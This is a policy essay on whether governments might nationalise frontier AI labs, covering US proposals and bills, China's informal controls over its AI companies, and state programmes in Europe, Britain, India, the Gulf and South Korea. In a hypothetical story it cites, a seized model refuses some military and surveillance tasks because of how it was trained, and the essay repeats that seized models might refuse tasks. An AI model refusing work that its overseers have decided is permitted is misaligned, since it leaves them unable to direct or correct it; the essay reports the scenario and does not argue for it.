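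A friendly purchase would probably cost more, since shareholders usually expect a premium. A 25 per cent premium would bring the price to nearly $1.9 trillion. A forced purchase would avoid the premium but lead to a long argument over value. OpenAI now seeks a valuation more than $500 billion above the one investors gave it in March 2026, so a court could face a very large disagreement over one firm.

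This money would go to existing shareholders, not towards new chips. The government would still have to honour Anthropic's computing commitments of roughly $800 billion, and would have less revenue to pay for them if customers left. Employees who own shares would receive large sums just when the government most needed them to stay.

### The case for a single project

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, would transform military power so quickly that a lead of a few months could decide a war. The state would have to secure it, he argues, because a start-up cannot protect something that valuable from a determined foreign intelligence service. He also objects to leaving a chief executive or a non-profit board in command of what would amount to a weapon. Courts, elections and military law have long restrained the US armed forces, whereas the labs'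 special governance arrangements, he writes, "collapsed the first time they were tested".

He also argues that a single project would be safer. If a training run produced worrying results, a single project with a comfortable lead could delay the next run by three months to investigate, while a private lab would have to worry that its rivals would carry on. Aschenbrenner admits he is not confident that a government project would handle such decisions well, but he thinks competing start-ups would do worse.

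The security argument has the most support. Hastings-Woodhouse cites RAND Corporation research finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a well-resourced state from stealing their weights. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further and says the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated all the frontier labs. But intelligence agencies could help protect several private labs without merging them, much as they help defence contractors.

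Government custody does not guarantee security either. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), a critique of a bill that would let the Energy Department demand model weights, counts 159 successful intrusions into the department's systems between 2010 and 2014. In July 2025 foreign hackers breached a site that makes about 80 per cent of the non-nuclear parts of US nuclear weapons.

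Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralise AGI development. She interviewed experts about how to make a centralised project safer, and recommends seven features:

- Technical staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever they scaled up training by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability.
- Both staff and leaders could halt work, and development would stop at agreed levels of risk.
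- Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal authority to refuse new training runs.
- Internal auditors and a separate risk team would check the people managing the risks.
- A geopolitics division would track rival countries' progress and plan for crises such as stolen weights or threats of attack.
- Another team would develop ways to verify an international agreement to limit AI.
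- The board would limit what AI systems could do when they carried out research themselves.

For emergencies, she suggests copying a US intelligence system called CRITIC, which in its first year cut the time urgent warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under an hour. A single project would make some of these features easier to enforce, because one board could stop all frontier training in the country. But most of them don't require state ownership. Congress could let a regulator refuse private training runs. If Congress created the project without the board, it would remove the check that the labs' competitors provide without replacing it.

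Aschenbrenner's main claim, which he calls a prediction, is that a frightening demonstration of what AI can do will lead to "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. Writing in 2024, he suggested that the demonstration might be autonomous hacking. He was right that hacking ability would alarm Washington, as that of Anthropic's Mythos models did in 2026. But the government responded with pre-release review and export controls, and left the labs separate. The forecast still has up to two years to come true. It will be hard to judge, because it allows for anything from outright nationalisation to defence contracting, and the labs already had defence contracts by 2025.

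### The case against it

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares a US national project with continued, lightly regulated private development. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants countries to agree to halt frontier AI, so they favour neither option.

| Risk | US national project | Private development, light regulation |
|---|---|---|
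| Humans lose control of AI | High | High |
| Criminals or terrorists misuse AI | Low | High |
| War between great powers | High | Medium |
| Lasting authoritarian rule or similar lock-in | High | Medium |

These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, but they show the trade-off a single project would involve. One guarded set of weights is harder for terrorists to obtain than several competing products, but a small group of officials would control the country's most capable AI with no domestic rival. Aschenbrenner worries that a chief executive could use superintelligence to overthrow the government, but officials running a national project would have the same opportunity. He trusts the constitution to restrain them, which depends on judges, legislators and journalists knowing what the project is doing. The secrecy that protects the project from spies would also hide much of its work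 from them.

A government that controlled AI would also have some control over information, since many people now use AI models to look things up and to write. The R Street Institute quotes Greg Lukianoff, who runs a free-speech organisation, warning that a government monopoly on advanced AI could "dominate and distort the production of knowledge".

The economic objection is that a monopoly has no competitors to expose its mistakes. R Street cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled US airline routes and prices. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter appointed to help fix the board, decided it had become so protective of existing airlines that the only remedy was to abolish it. Hallard credits OpenAI's strength in mathematics and science to an early bet on reasoning models, and a single project would make fewer such bets. But separate labs spend heavily on repeating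 one another's work, and a single project could pool their chips. Which matters more depends on whether progress comes mainly from new ideas or from more computing power.

A national project could also intensify the race with China. Barnett and Scher argue that a project meant to give the United States unilateral control over global AI development would provoke an arms race, though Aschenbrenner thinks China will build a formidable programme whatever the United States does. Disruption at home could also erase the American lead. Hallard put that lead at about seven months in early 2026, so a merger that stopped work for that long could let Chinese labs catch up.

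### How pressure could ruin a lab

Hallard spent several years in technical work at a frontier lab. He assumes that the government will find a legal way to get what it wants, and asks what it would be left with. His answer is an invented story about Anthropic:

1. The government uses a priority order to get an existing model on its own terms. Within three months, competitors are selling something better.
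2. It obtains the newest model, but the model refuses some military and surveillance tasks because of how Anthropic trained it.
3. After a court battle, the government forces Anthropic to retrain the model. Resentful staff stop working late and start documenting everything to protect themselves, so the job takes twice as long as usual.
4. Three or four important researchers resign within a month, probably starting with those who work on making models safe. Anthropic has to reorganise their teams, which slows its other research.
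5. Investors worry about further interference. The company's valuation falls, and it struggles to pay for the computing power it has promised to buy. The government guarantees these payments in return for board seats and closer supervision.
6. Security clearances divide the workforce, and employees' shares lose value. More of them leave, followed by customers, whose use of the model had supplied data for training the next one.

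In Hallard's account, the government ends up controlling a lab that has fallen behind, because no lab has a reliable recipe for a better model and much depends on the judgement of a few people. Many of those people are already rich, and California does not enforce non-compete agreements, so they are free to join a rival. He points out that Meta hired leading researchers on enormous pay packages and still failed to catch up. This is fair evidence that money alone doesn't make a good team, but we can learn little from it about how a team behaves under coercion.

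Events since February 2026 fit only part of Hallard's account. The Pentagon threatened Anthropic and excluded it, but investors were not put off. The company's valuation passed $900 billion by June and was heading for $1.5 trillion by the autumn. Political risk therefore did much less financial damage than Hallard expected, at least during a boom and with a court blocking the broadest measures. His central claim remains untested because the government never made Anthropic retrain a model. Anthropic's refusal may even have helped it keep the researchers who would have objected.

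Some lab employees are willing to oppose their employers' plans. In September 2026, current staff at several AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed a bill to ban superintelligence (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). People who will do this publicly might well refuse to work on a secret military project, but we can't tell from a handful of signatures how many of their colleagues would leave.

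Hallard's argument applies best to the takeover of one lab, since its staff could move to another. If the government merged every American lab, unhappy researchers would have to go abroad, work on open models or leave the field, so fewer would probably resign. Those who stayed could still work slowly, and no domestic competitor would be left to take over if the project stalled.

### Whether automation weakens the staff

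Hallard himself raises the best objection to his argument. Labs are trying to automate their research, and a lab that depends on 15 executives is much easier to control than one that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers. Governments know how to put pressure on executives through board seats, regulation and personal liability. If automation succeeds, the state could wait until it no longer matters whether the researchers leave. Hallard calls this "nationalization by patience" and thinks it may be the most likely outcome in the long run.

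Hallard expects automation to reach support, operations and finance jobs first, and then software engineering. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, has a project called MacroHard that aims to automate much of its software and operational work. Labs have a strong reason to keep automating, because most of their daily work is programming and a better coding model helps them build the next model sooner.

He is less sure about the core researchers, and thinks nobody inside the labs knows either. The last 50 people in a lab might keep their bargaining power indefinitely because nothing could replace their judgement, or the number of irreplaceable people might keep shrinking faster than anyone expects.

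Automation is therefore likely to weaken the position of ordinary engineers before that of senior researchers, whom Hallard expects to leave first. It would also put more of a lab's research ability into its model weights, which a government can seize. A state that took the weights and enough chips to run them would then acquire part of the lab's research workforce, although the models might refuse some tasks, as Claude does in Hallard's story.

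Faster research would also make a disruption more damaging. If AI doubled the pace of progress at every lab, a lab that lost three months to resignations and reorganisation would fall as far behind its rivals as it would have by losing six months at the old pace. For now, a forced takeover would probably still do serious damage. If a government waited, it would find the staff easier to replace, but increasingly powerful systems would stay in private hands, which supporters of a takeover want to prevent.

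### What bills in Congress say

Two proposals in Congress mention nationalising AI, but neither would authorise it. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. Their bill would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. Those who refused could not release their models and would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

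Under section 5(b)(8), the programme's duties would include drawing up options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", to prevent or manage superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. The bill does not authorise the government to seize a company or provide money to buy one. Congress would need to pass another law to act on the options.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, released a discussion draft of her much longer TRUMP AMERICA AI Act on 18 March 2026 (*Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Section 603(b)(8) repeats the Hawley-Blumenthal clause word for word. Her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* describes the testing programme but leaves out nationalisation. The Foundation for American Innovation noticed the clause and accused Blackburn of flirting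 with nationalisation.

That accusation rests on a single clause, which is better read as a request for a contingency plan than as a goal. Hawley told Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, that he was "not a huge fan" of having "big government owning Big Tech", and would prefer to break the companies up. The demand for model weights would change far more in practice than the clause would, because it would apply as soon as the programme began, whether or not superintelligence was close.

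The bill that the AI company employees endorsed would take more decisions away from the labs. As Cappelletti describes it, the bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence permanently, pause the most advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and require federal approval before deployment. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. The labs would keep their owners, but the government would decide whether they could build their most important product.

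## How China directs its AI companies without owning them

Chinese companies need official approval before they can offer a chatbot to the public, which no US law requires. But the leading Chinese labs are still private, and officials direct them using the separate controls in the table.

| Instrument | Who acts | What the company must do | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model registration** | Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator | Assess and register a public AI service | The CAC can suspend the service |
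| **Golden share** | Funds linked to the CAC | Sell about 1 per cent of a subsidiary and accept a state-appointed director | It risks trouble with the regulator that licenses it |
| **Party committee** | Communist Party members on the staff | Let them organise and give them the means to do so | It breaks company law |
| **State investment** | National and city funds | Accept a state shareholder, sometimes with votes | It has to find money elsewhere |
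| **State purchasing and compute** | Government agencies and state-owned firms | Meet the buyer's or supplier's terms | It loses sales or computing power |
| **Chip guidance** | Ministries and customs | Avoid certain foreign chips unless "necessary" | Customs can stop the shipment |
| **Travel limits** | Government agencies, sometimes the employer | Have key staff seek approval before going abroad | Border officers can turn them back |
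| **Takeover review** | National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency | Abandon or reverse a foreign purchase | Its founders may be unable to leave China |

### Registration, golden shares and party committees

Since August 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has required AI services that could influence public opinion to register. Under a 2024 technical standard, a company tests its model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions. At least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse. Much of the testing concerns political content. By the end of 2024, 302 services had registered.

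These rules cover only models offered to the public in mainland China, so a lab can train a model, use it internally or sell it abroad without registering it. Registration therefore gives the CAC little say over research, though the CAC controls domestic releases much more tightly than US officials do.

Golden shares also began as a way to control content. In April 2021 an investment company partly owned by a CAC-backed fund took 1 per cent of Beijing ByteDance Technology, which held licences for some of ByteDance's Chinese news and video services. The investor also got one of the unit's three board seats, which went to a CAC official. In January 2023 the Financial Times reported that another CAC-linked entity had taken 1 per cent of Guangzhou Lujiao, an Alibaba media subsidiary. Both stakes are in subsidiaries rather than the parent companies, and neither was aimed at AI models.

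A state investor with 1 per cent of the shares cannot win a shareholder vote, and on a three-person board the other two directors can normally outvote the one it appoints. The stake matters mainly because that director can report back to the regulator that licenses the business.

Party committees inside companies are another channel of influence. Three party members are enough to form a branch, and company law requires the company to support its activities. In state-owned firms the party committee discusses major decisions before the board does, but in private firms it has no such formal role.

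Regulators had plenty of power over ByteDance before the state took its golden share in the company. In April 2018, three years earlier, they shut down ByteDance's popular joke app, Neihan Duanzi. In response, the founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised publicly, promised to strengthen party work in the company and said he would increase the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000.

### State money in private labs

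DeepSeek took no outside investment until June 2026, when it raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion). Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, required commercial investors to invest through a partnership he manages, which gave them no voting rights and barred them from selling for five years. Only the state's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund could invest directly, with voting rights and no restriction on selling, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*.

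CIW's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* concludes that companies dealing with DeepSeek now effectively have to deal with both Liang and Beijing. The fund's shares alone don't support this, because Liang kept roughly 84 per cent control and could outvote the fund on everything. AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* reports that a luggage maker with a tiny indirect holding disclosed a price that valued DeepSeek at about 351 billion yuan. At that valuation, the fund's investment of about 1 billion yuan would give it about 0.3 per cent of the company. DeepSeek's plan to list its shares in Shanghai gives officials more leverage, because regulators have to approve the listing.

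State-linked investors supplied 27 per cent of the 105.5 billion yuan DeepSeek raised in its second round, up from 2 per cent in the first, according to World Journal's *DeepSeek第2輪千億融資 騰訊寧王領跑 引30家投資人入場*. China Mobile and CITIC Securities invested 8 billion yuan each. At the reported valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, all the state-linked money in the round would have bought less than 5 per cent of DeepSeek. Liang would remain in charge even if all those shares carried votes.

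City governments invest for more local reasons. In March 2025 a fund run by Hangzhou's city investment group joined a funding round of more than 1 billion yuan for Zhipu, now known as Z.ai. According to HotNews.ro's *Unul dintre „tigrii AI” chinezești obține o finanțare uriașă*, Zhipu said it would focus on businesses in the surrounding province and the Yangtze delta. A state stake like this can influence where a company does business without giving officials control of its models. State-connected investors are common in much of Chinese private industry, so their presence in AI is not unusual.

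### State buyers, compute and the promise to private firms

State-owned firms buy from Chinese labs and sell to them. The Cairo Review essay reports that the agency overseeing the largest state firms has told them to invest more in computing power and support the wider use of AI. China Mobile and China Telecom, for example, rent out computing power and now have money in DeepSeek. A lab that displeased the government could lose a customer, a supplier and an investor at once, although no case of this is publicly known.

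The Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, could extend this influence. According to The Cairo Review essay, it provides for government purchases of computing services, leasing of computing power, evaluation of models, and national monitoring and dispatch of computing capacity (deciding which machines run which work). If officials dispatched a large part of the country's capacity, they could give one lab priority over another, much as a US president might under the allocation power in the Defense Production Act. They could do so as the owner of the machines, without issuing a legal order to the lab.

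The Private Economy Promotion Law, in force since May 2025, promises private firms a lasting place in the economy and equal treatment in the market. It opens major national research facilities to them and lets capable firms lead national research projects. It allows expropriation only in the public interest, by lawful procedures and with fair compensation. A lab could not rely on a court to stop a takeover that the party leadership wanted, but the law shows that the leadership wants private investment and knows that fear of seizure would discourage it.

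### Guidance on chips

The government has also restricted which foreign chips its companies buy. Nvidia's H200 is much better for training large models than the chips Chinese firms make, and Washington approved its export in January 2026. Within days, officials summoned Chinese technology companies and told them not to buy it unless necessary, as Asia Financial's *China Puts Strict Curbs on Purchases of Nvidia’s H200 Chips* reports. They also told customs agents to keep it out. Chinese firms had ordered more than two million H200s, worth some $54 billion, though Nvidia had only 700,000 in stock.

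The officials did not define "necessary". The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) suggests they were vague on purpose, so that they could relax the policy if Chinese models fell behind. The vagueness also gives officials more control than a published rule would, because a company can't tell whether it may buy without asking them. Officials also considered requiring H200 buyers to buy a certain proportion of Chinese chips.

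A Chinese university with close military ties still bought some H200s in October 2026 despite being on a US export blacklist, according to procurement records described in ChinaTechNews' *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026). Beijing had discussed exempting universities, so the sale may have evaded American controls without breaking Chinese ones. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it would stop selling the H200 to China (ServerNews' *NVIDIA больше не будет продавать Китаю ускорители H200* (2026)).

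Domestic chipmakers have benefited from Beijing's guidance. By May 2026 they had 41 per cent of China's AI chip market, according to figures from the research firm IDC in The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. American export controls also pushed buyers towards Chinese chips, so the guidance accounts for only part of that share.

### Limits on staff travel

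DeepSeek's success in early 2025 soon led to restrictions on its staff. Osawa and Liu, in *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded*, reported that company executives had forbidden some of its model developers to travel abroad freely. It is not clear how much officials had to do with the order.

By May 2026 government agencies were limiting travel directly, requiring selected founders, researchers and executives at private firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, to get approval before going abroad. Officials chose them for their importance to the country, not simply their rank, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. China has long restricted nuclear scientists and state-company executives in this way, but including private firms was unusual. In September the government extended the requirement to the spouses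 and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short holidays.

The approval list seems to rest on informal authority, because it covers people who have broken no rule. State Council Order No. 841, a new regulation that took effect on 15 September, is a doubtful legal basis for the wider limits, though 吳 (2026) describes it as one in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*. Article 4 lets officials bar a citizen from leaving if the person has broken export-control or technology-transfer rules and may endanger industrial or technological security. According to Mondaq's *In-Depth Analysis Of State Council Order No. 841*, nobody can be barred solely because of an occupation or employer.

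The regulation still gives officials a strong threat. If notice might harm national security, they can ban someone from leaving China without telling that person, according to ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026). National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans* found no limit on how long a ban under the export-control clause can last. Chinese immigration officials say the regulation won't restrict normal travel.

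### The reversal of Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus makes an AI agent that can browse the web and write reports. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, started in China in 2022. In summer 2025 Manus moved to Singapore and laid off staff in China. Meta bought it for about $2 billion at the end of December.

China's commerce ministry said on 8 January 2026 that it would examine Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus (Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026)). In March the authorities barred two Manus co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*. On 27 April the foreign investment review office of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) prohibited the purchase and told everyone involved to withdraw.

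The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) describes it as probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in China's AI sector under the 2021 security-review rules. The law firm O'Melveny points out that the NDRC referred to the Manus "project" rather than a particular company. This wording let officials focus on the business's origins in China despite its registration in Singapore.

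Chinese lawyers quoted in Yicai Global's *China Orders Meta to Unwind USD2 Billion Takeover of AI Startup Manus* suggest a different objection, that Manus may have exported restricted technology without a licence when it moved its people and code to Singapore. If so, the company may have been in legal trouble before Meta made an offer.

Meta undid its acquisition of Manus after China ordered it to. Someone briefed on the decision had told the Financial Times that a completed deal was hard to undo, and that the order was mainly a warning and a bargaining chip before a summit between Presidents Xi and Trump (The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*). On 11 August Manus told some users that it would delete data they had created since the acquisition (ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026)). By September the founders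 were running Manus independently again, still from Singapore. Its future ownership was unsettled, and Tencent was in talks that could make it Manus's largest shareholder (China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026)).

Beijing overruled Manus's owners on one of their most important decisions, whom to sell to, without taking a stake in the company. As in the Dutch intervention in Nexperia, the state wanted to stop technology from going abroad. The case also gives Chinese founders who want foreign investors a reason to leave China earlier, before they have built anything that officials might claim as Chinese technology.

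### Why Beijing might not seize a lab

Chinese officials would face fewer legal obstacles to a takeover than American officials, but many of the same practical problems. The most serious would be keeping staff. DeepSeek has lost researchers to Xiaomi, ByteDance and Tencent and, according to CIW, decided to raise money mainly to keep the rest. If the state seized DeepSeek and replaced its share options with civil-service pay, more researchers would probably leave.

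Travel limits weaken this argument somewhat, because researchers who can't go abroad have fewer alternatives. But they could still join another Chinese company, and the state would have to take over the whole industry to prevent that.

Another reason for China not to take over its AI labs is that doing so could slow them down. The Cairo Review essay argues that a nationalised lab could become more responsive to its bureaucratic superiors than to customers or new research. China also has several strong labs that compete with one another, so officials can let them try different approaches and spread the best one. After a takeover, officials would largely decide which approaches to try.

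If Beijing owned a lab, foreign users who chose the lab's open-weight models to avoid depending on Washington might also be less willing to adopt the next version. This is the weakest of the three reasons in a serious crisis, when Beijing might care much less about foreign customers.

### Five conditions for harsher measures

The Cairo Review essay, published in June 2026, lists five circumstances in which Beijing would consider going further:

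1. A lab or model becomes indispensable to the state, but the company resists official guidance on military, security or social uses.
2. A model causes a major safety or political incident, such as a serious cyberattack, help with a biological weapon or large-scale unrest.
3. War or an acute crisis breaks out, for example over Taiwan, or sanctions threaten China's access to computing power.
4. The United States or an allied lab crosses a dangerous capability threshold while China still depends on private firms whose incentives differ from the state's.
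5. The state loses control of computing power because labs use data centres abroad, foreign cloud services or foreign ownership structures.

The essay calls the fourth perhaps the most important, and it is the one that events in 2026 came closest to. Chinese officials worried that the United States could use Anthropic's Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese software. In response, they discussed limiting exports of Chinese models but did not change who owned the labs. This suggests that Beijing will try many other measures before it seizes a company, although Mythos may not have been alarming enough to prompt a seizure.

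### Are Chinese labs already nationalised in all but name?

The Chinese government arguably directs the country's AI companies without owning them. Officials can decide whether a chatbot reaches the Chinese public, which chips a lab may buy, whether its researchers may take a holiday abroad and whether its founders may sell to an American company. Some of this control is informal, so companies may also obey instructions that outsiders never hear about.

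The best evidence against the claim comes from a September 2026 investigation by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Anthropic had accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of secretly passing their own customers' requests to Claude. It counted more than 23 million exchanges from Moonshot between May and July, and 12.1 million from DeepSeek in 14 days (Asianet Newsable's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Reportedly Face China Scrutiny Over Anthropic Claims*). Some of these exchanges contained Chinese police data. The CAC then sent officials to both companies' offices to interview executives and staff (The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks*).

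If Anthropic is right, two of China's most closely watched labs were sending sensitive data to an American competitor, and the regulator investigated only after the competitor published its findings. This doesn't prove that the labs are independent, because managers of state-owned companies also hide things from the government. But it is hard to believe that officials were running the labs' daily operations.

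The Cairo Review essay also says there is no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in the country's military industry, while the Pentagon and US intelligence agencies already use American models. Military work is often secret, so the lack of evidence means less than it would in other fields. Still, a state that had taken over its labs would probably use them for military work.

The claim is therefore an exaggeration. Beijing has the most control over a lab's dealings with foreigners and the Chinese public, and much less over its research, hiring and prices. In the terms used for the United States, this is an advanced form of soft nationalisation. It would become nationalisation if officials regularly chose a lab's research projects or replaced its managers.

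### The next step in a crisis

The Cairo Review essay predicts that Beijing will begin with measures short of seizure, including tighter licensing, compulsory government access to models, control over computing power and limits on foreign access. Limits on foreign access would probably come first, because officials have already discussed them with companies. Over about a month in mid-2026, the commerce ministry led talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting overseas use of China's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* reports that the proposals covered closed and open-weight models, including unreleased ones. In July it was unclear whether or when they would take effect.

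The state could impose such limits quickly and without having to manage anything. A lab that can tell where its users are could close its service to foreigners, but one that can't might have to shut out everyone for a time, as Anthropic did with Fable. With open-weight models, officials could only stop the next release. In a war, Beijing might also take control of computing power at about the same time, since state firms already own a lot of it.

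Outsiders could detect limits on foreign access fairly easily, because foreign customers would lose their accounts or a lab that normally publishes its weights would release a new model only inside China. A single case would be weak evidence of an official instruction, since a company might keep its weights private to make more money. If several competing labs stopped publishing within a few weeks of one another, an instruction would be the more likely explanation. The commerce ministry might also add AI models to its public list of restricted technology exports, which would confirm that the government was behind the limits.

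Control over computing power would be harder to see. The best evidence would probably come from public tenders, which revealed the university's H200 purchase, and from stock-exchange filings by companies that rent or supply data centres. Cloud customers might also complain that other work had been moved ahead of theirs. Private instructions to a lab's managers would leave the fewest traces. Much of what outsiders know about the chip guidance and travel limits came from unnamed sources who spoke to Bloomberg, Reuters and The Information, and such sources might be much less willing to talk during a crisis.

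## What governments outside the United States and China do

Most governments could not nationalise a frontier lab, because the companies that train the most capable models are nearly all American or Chinese. A government elsewhere has authority over a lab's local office, its local customers and perhaps a data centre it rents there. Seizing the office or data centre would not give the government control of the people who train the models, and probably not of the weights either.

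Britain comes closest to being an exception. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Google has owned it since 2014 and supplies its chips and data centres. If the British government took over the London company, staff could resign, and those who stayed would lose most of the computing power they work with. France has an independent developer, Mistral, but its models have trailed the leading American ones.

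Governments without a frontier lab try to control computing power, data, a national model developer, or the terms on which foreign companies operate. Rules for foreign companies are the cheapest option. The EU's AI Act, for example, lets the European Commission fine the maker of a general-purpose model or order the model off the European market. But the Commission can't make a company keep supplying a model, and European users might suffer more from a withdrawal than the company would. Data rules can also leave a country dependent on foreign companies. A health ministry can require patient records to stay on servers inside the country and still need a foreign company's model to read them.

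### Five programmes compared

| | What the state provides | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| **European Union** | 19 "AI factories" built around public supercomputers, and a plan to raise €20 billion for up to five much larger sites | A say in who uses the machines |
| **United Kingdom** | Up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit, plus public supercomputers | Influence over British AI start-ups; a separate law lets ministers block takeovers |
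| **India** | Subsidised chips for selected developers | Reportedly, 1 to 2 per cent of one developer, Sarvam |
| **Gulf states** | Money from sovereign wealth funds, land and energy | Small stakes in American labs, and data centres at home |
| **South Korea** | A planned equity investment of 4.7 trillion won ($3.48 billion) | Shares in a national frontier project |

An AI factory gives start-ups and researchers free or cheap use of a supercomputer and its support staff. The EU's planned "gigafactories" would each hold about 100,000 advanced chips, with private investors paying much of the cost. In June 2025 the Commission said it had received 76 expressions of interest in building them. Once the gigafactories were built, European officials would help decide who could train a large model in Europe, but the sites would still depend on American-designed chips, whose export Washington can restrict.

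Britain's investment law gives ministers more power than its AI budget does. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, a buyer must notify the government before taking more than 25 per cent of a company that does certain work in any of 17 sensitive sectors, including AI. Ministers can block the deal or undo it. In November 2022 they ordered Nexperia, the Chinese-owned Dutch chipmaker, to sell at least 86 per cent of a factory in Newport, Wales. The Netherlands has a screening law too, and the law firm Taylor Wessing expected the Dutch government to extend it to some AI technologies. These laws apply mainly when ownership of a company, or influence over it, changes. Google bought DeepMind seven years before Parliament passed the British Act, so ministers cannot use the Act to undo that purchase.

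Gulf governments have bought stakes in American AI labs. Abu Dhabi's technology fund MGX has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic. These investments give the funds a share of any gains but little power, since Anthropic's founders can outvote every other shareholder on general matters. The Gulf states have more control over the data centres they are building at home, though these need American chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips to each of two companies, the Emirati firm G42 and Saudi Arabia's state-owned Humain, but Washington could refuse their next request.

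India could become a shareholder more cheaply, by taking shares in return for subsidised computing. Its government has allocated 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips to Sarvam, a Bengaluru start-up that builds models for Indian languages, according to Hindustan Times' *Should the government own a piece of AI companies?* The chips come through the IndiaAI Mission, a public programme that pays up to 40 per cent of selected developers' computing costs. In return, Sarvam would give the government convertible instruments, which can later turn into shares. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* puts the company's value at $1.5 billion, so a stake of 1 to 2 per cent would be worth $15 million to $30 million. The conversion depended on Sarvam finishing a funding round, and as of early December there is no sign that it has happened.

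A holding that small would not let Indian officials run Sarvam, but it would give taxpayers something back if the company succeeded. One of Sarvam's founders told Das that the company was open to government ownership (*Sarvam open to govt owning stake in frontier model firms*). Another founder, Vivek Raghavan, warned in November that dependence on foreign models could make India a "digital colony" (Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026)). Both have an interest in continued public support.

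Critics of the Sarvam stake doubt that a model is a suitable public asset. Harish Mehta, a founder of India's software industry association, told Hindustan Times that roads and power plants last, while a model needs constant improvement by people who can leave. Jaspreet Bindra, who runs an AI consultancy, accepts government equity when access to scarce computing power greatly reduces a company's risk. But he says in *What Centre's proposed stake in Sarvam means for India's AI ambitions* that it "should be the exception, not the model". He would rather the state built infrastructure that every developer could use. Shared chips seem the safer investment for India, because the government can give them to another team if Sarvam fails.

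### South Korea's change of plan

In June 2025 South Korea launched a contest to build national AI models, which aimed to reach at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models, as Nam (2026) reported in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. Five teams entered, and the government planned to eliminate teams until two remained.

Under the rules, officials had to decide what makes a model Korean. Naver, the country's dominant internet company, lost its place in the first round because its model processed images and sound with ready-made components linked to Chinese organisations. In *Sovereign AI and the limits of autonomy*, Yoo asks what independence can mean when nobody builds a serious AI system in isolation. The rules would have made more sense if officials had ranked components by how much harm a foreign supplier could do.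 A component that a Korean company already holds and can inspect poses less risk than a service that someone abroad can switch off.

Motif, a start-up that joined the competition after the first cut, was eliminated in the second round, while LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced to the third. Motif had scored 47 on a widely used benchmark index, higher than the other three teams, which scored 31 to 37, according to Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*. Motif asked the science ministry to publish its detailed scores, and the ministry defended its weighting. A vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, later admitted that the competition had stigmatised the losers.

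By October the government had decided that the contest was too small. Ryu said officials and companies agreed that global competition had changed completely since Anthropic previewed Mythos in April. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that the new frontier project would spend 3.9 trillion won on 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won on training data. The old plan offered each of the two winners only 1,000 chips. Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, expects the winners to be named in February and the frontier project to start in March 2027.

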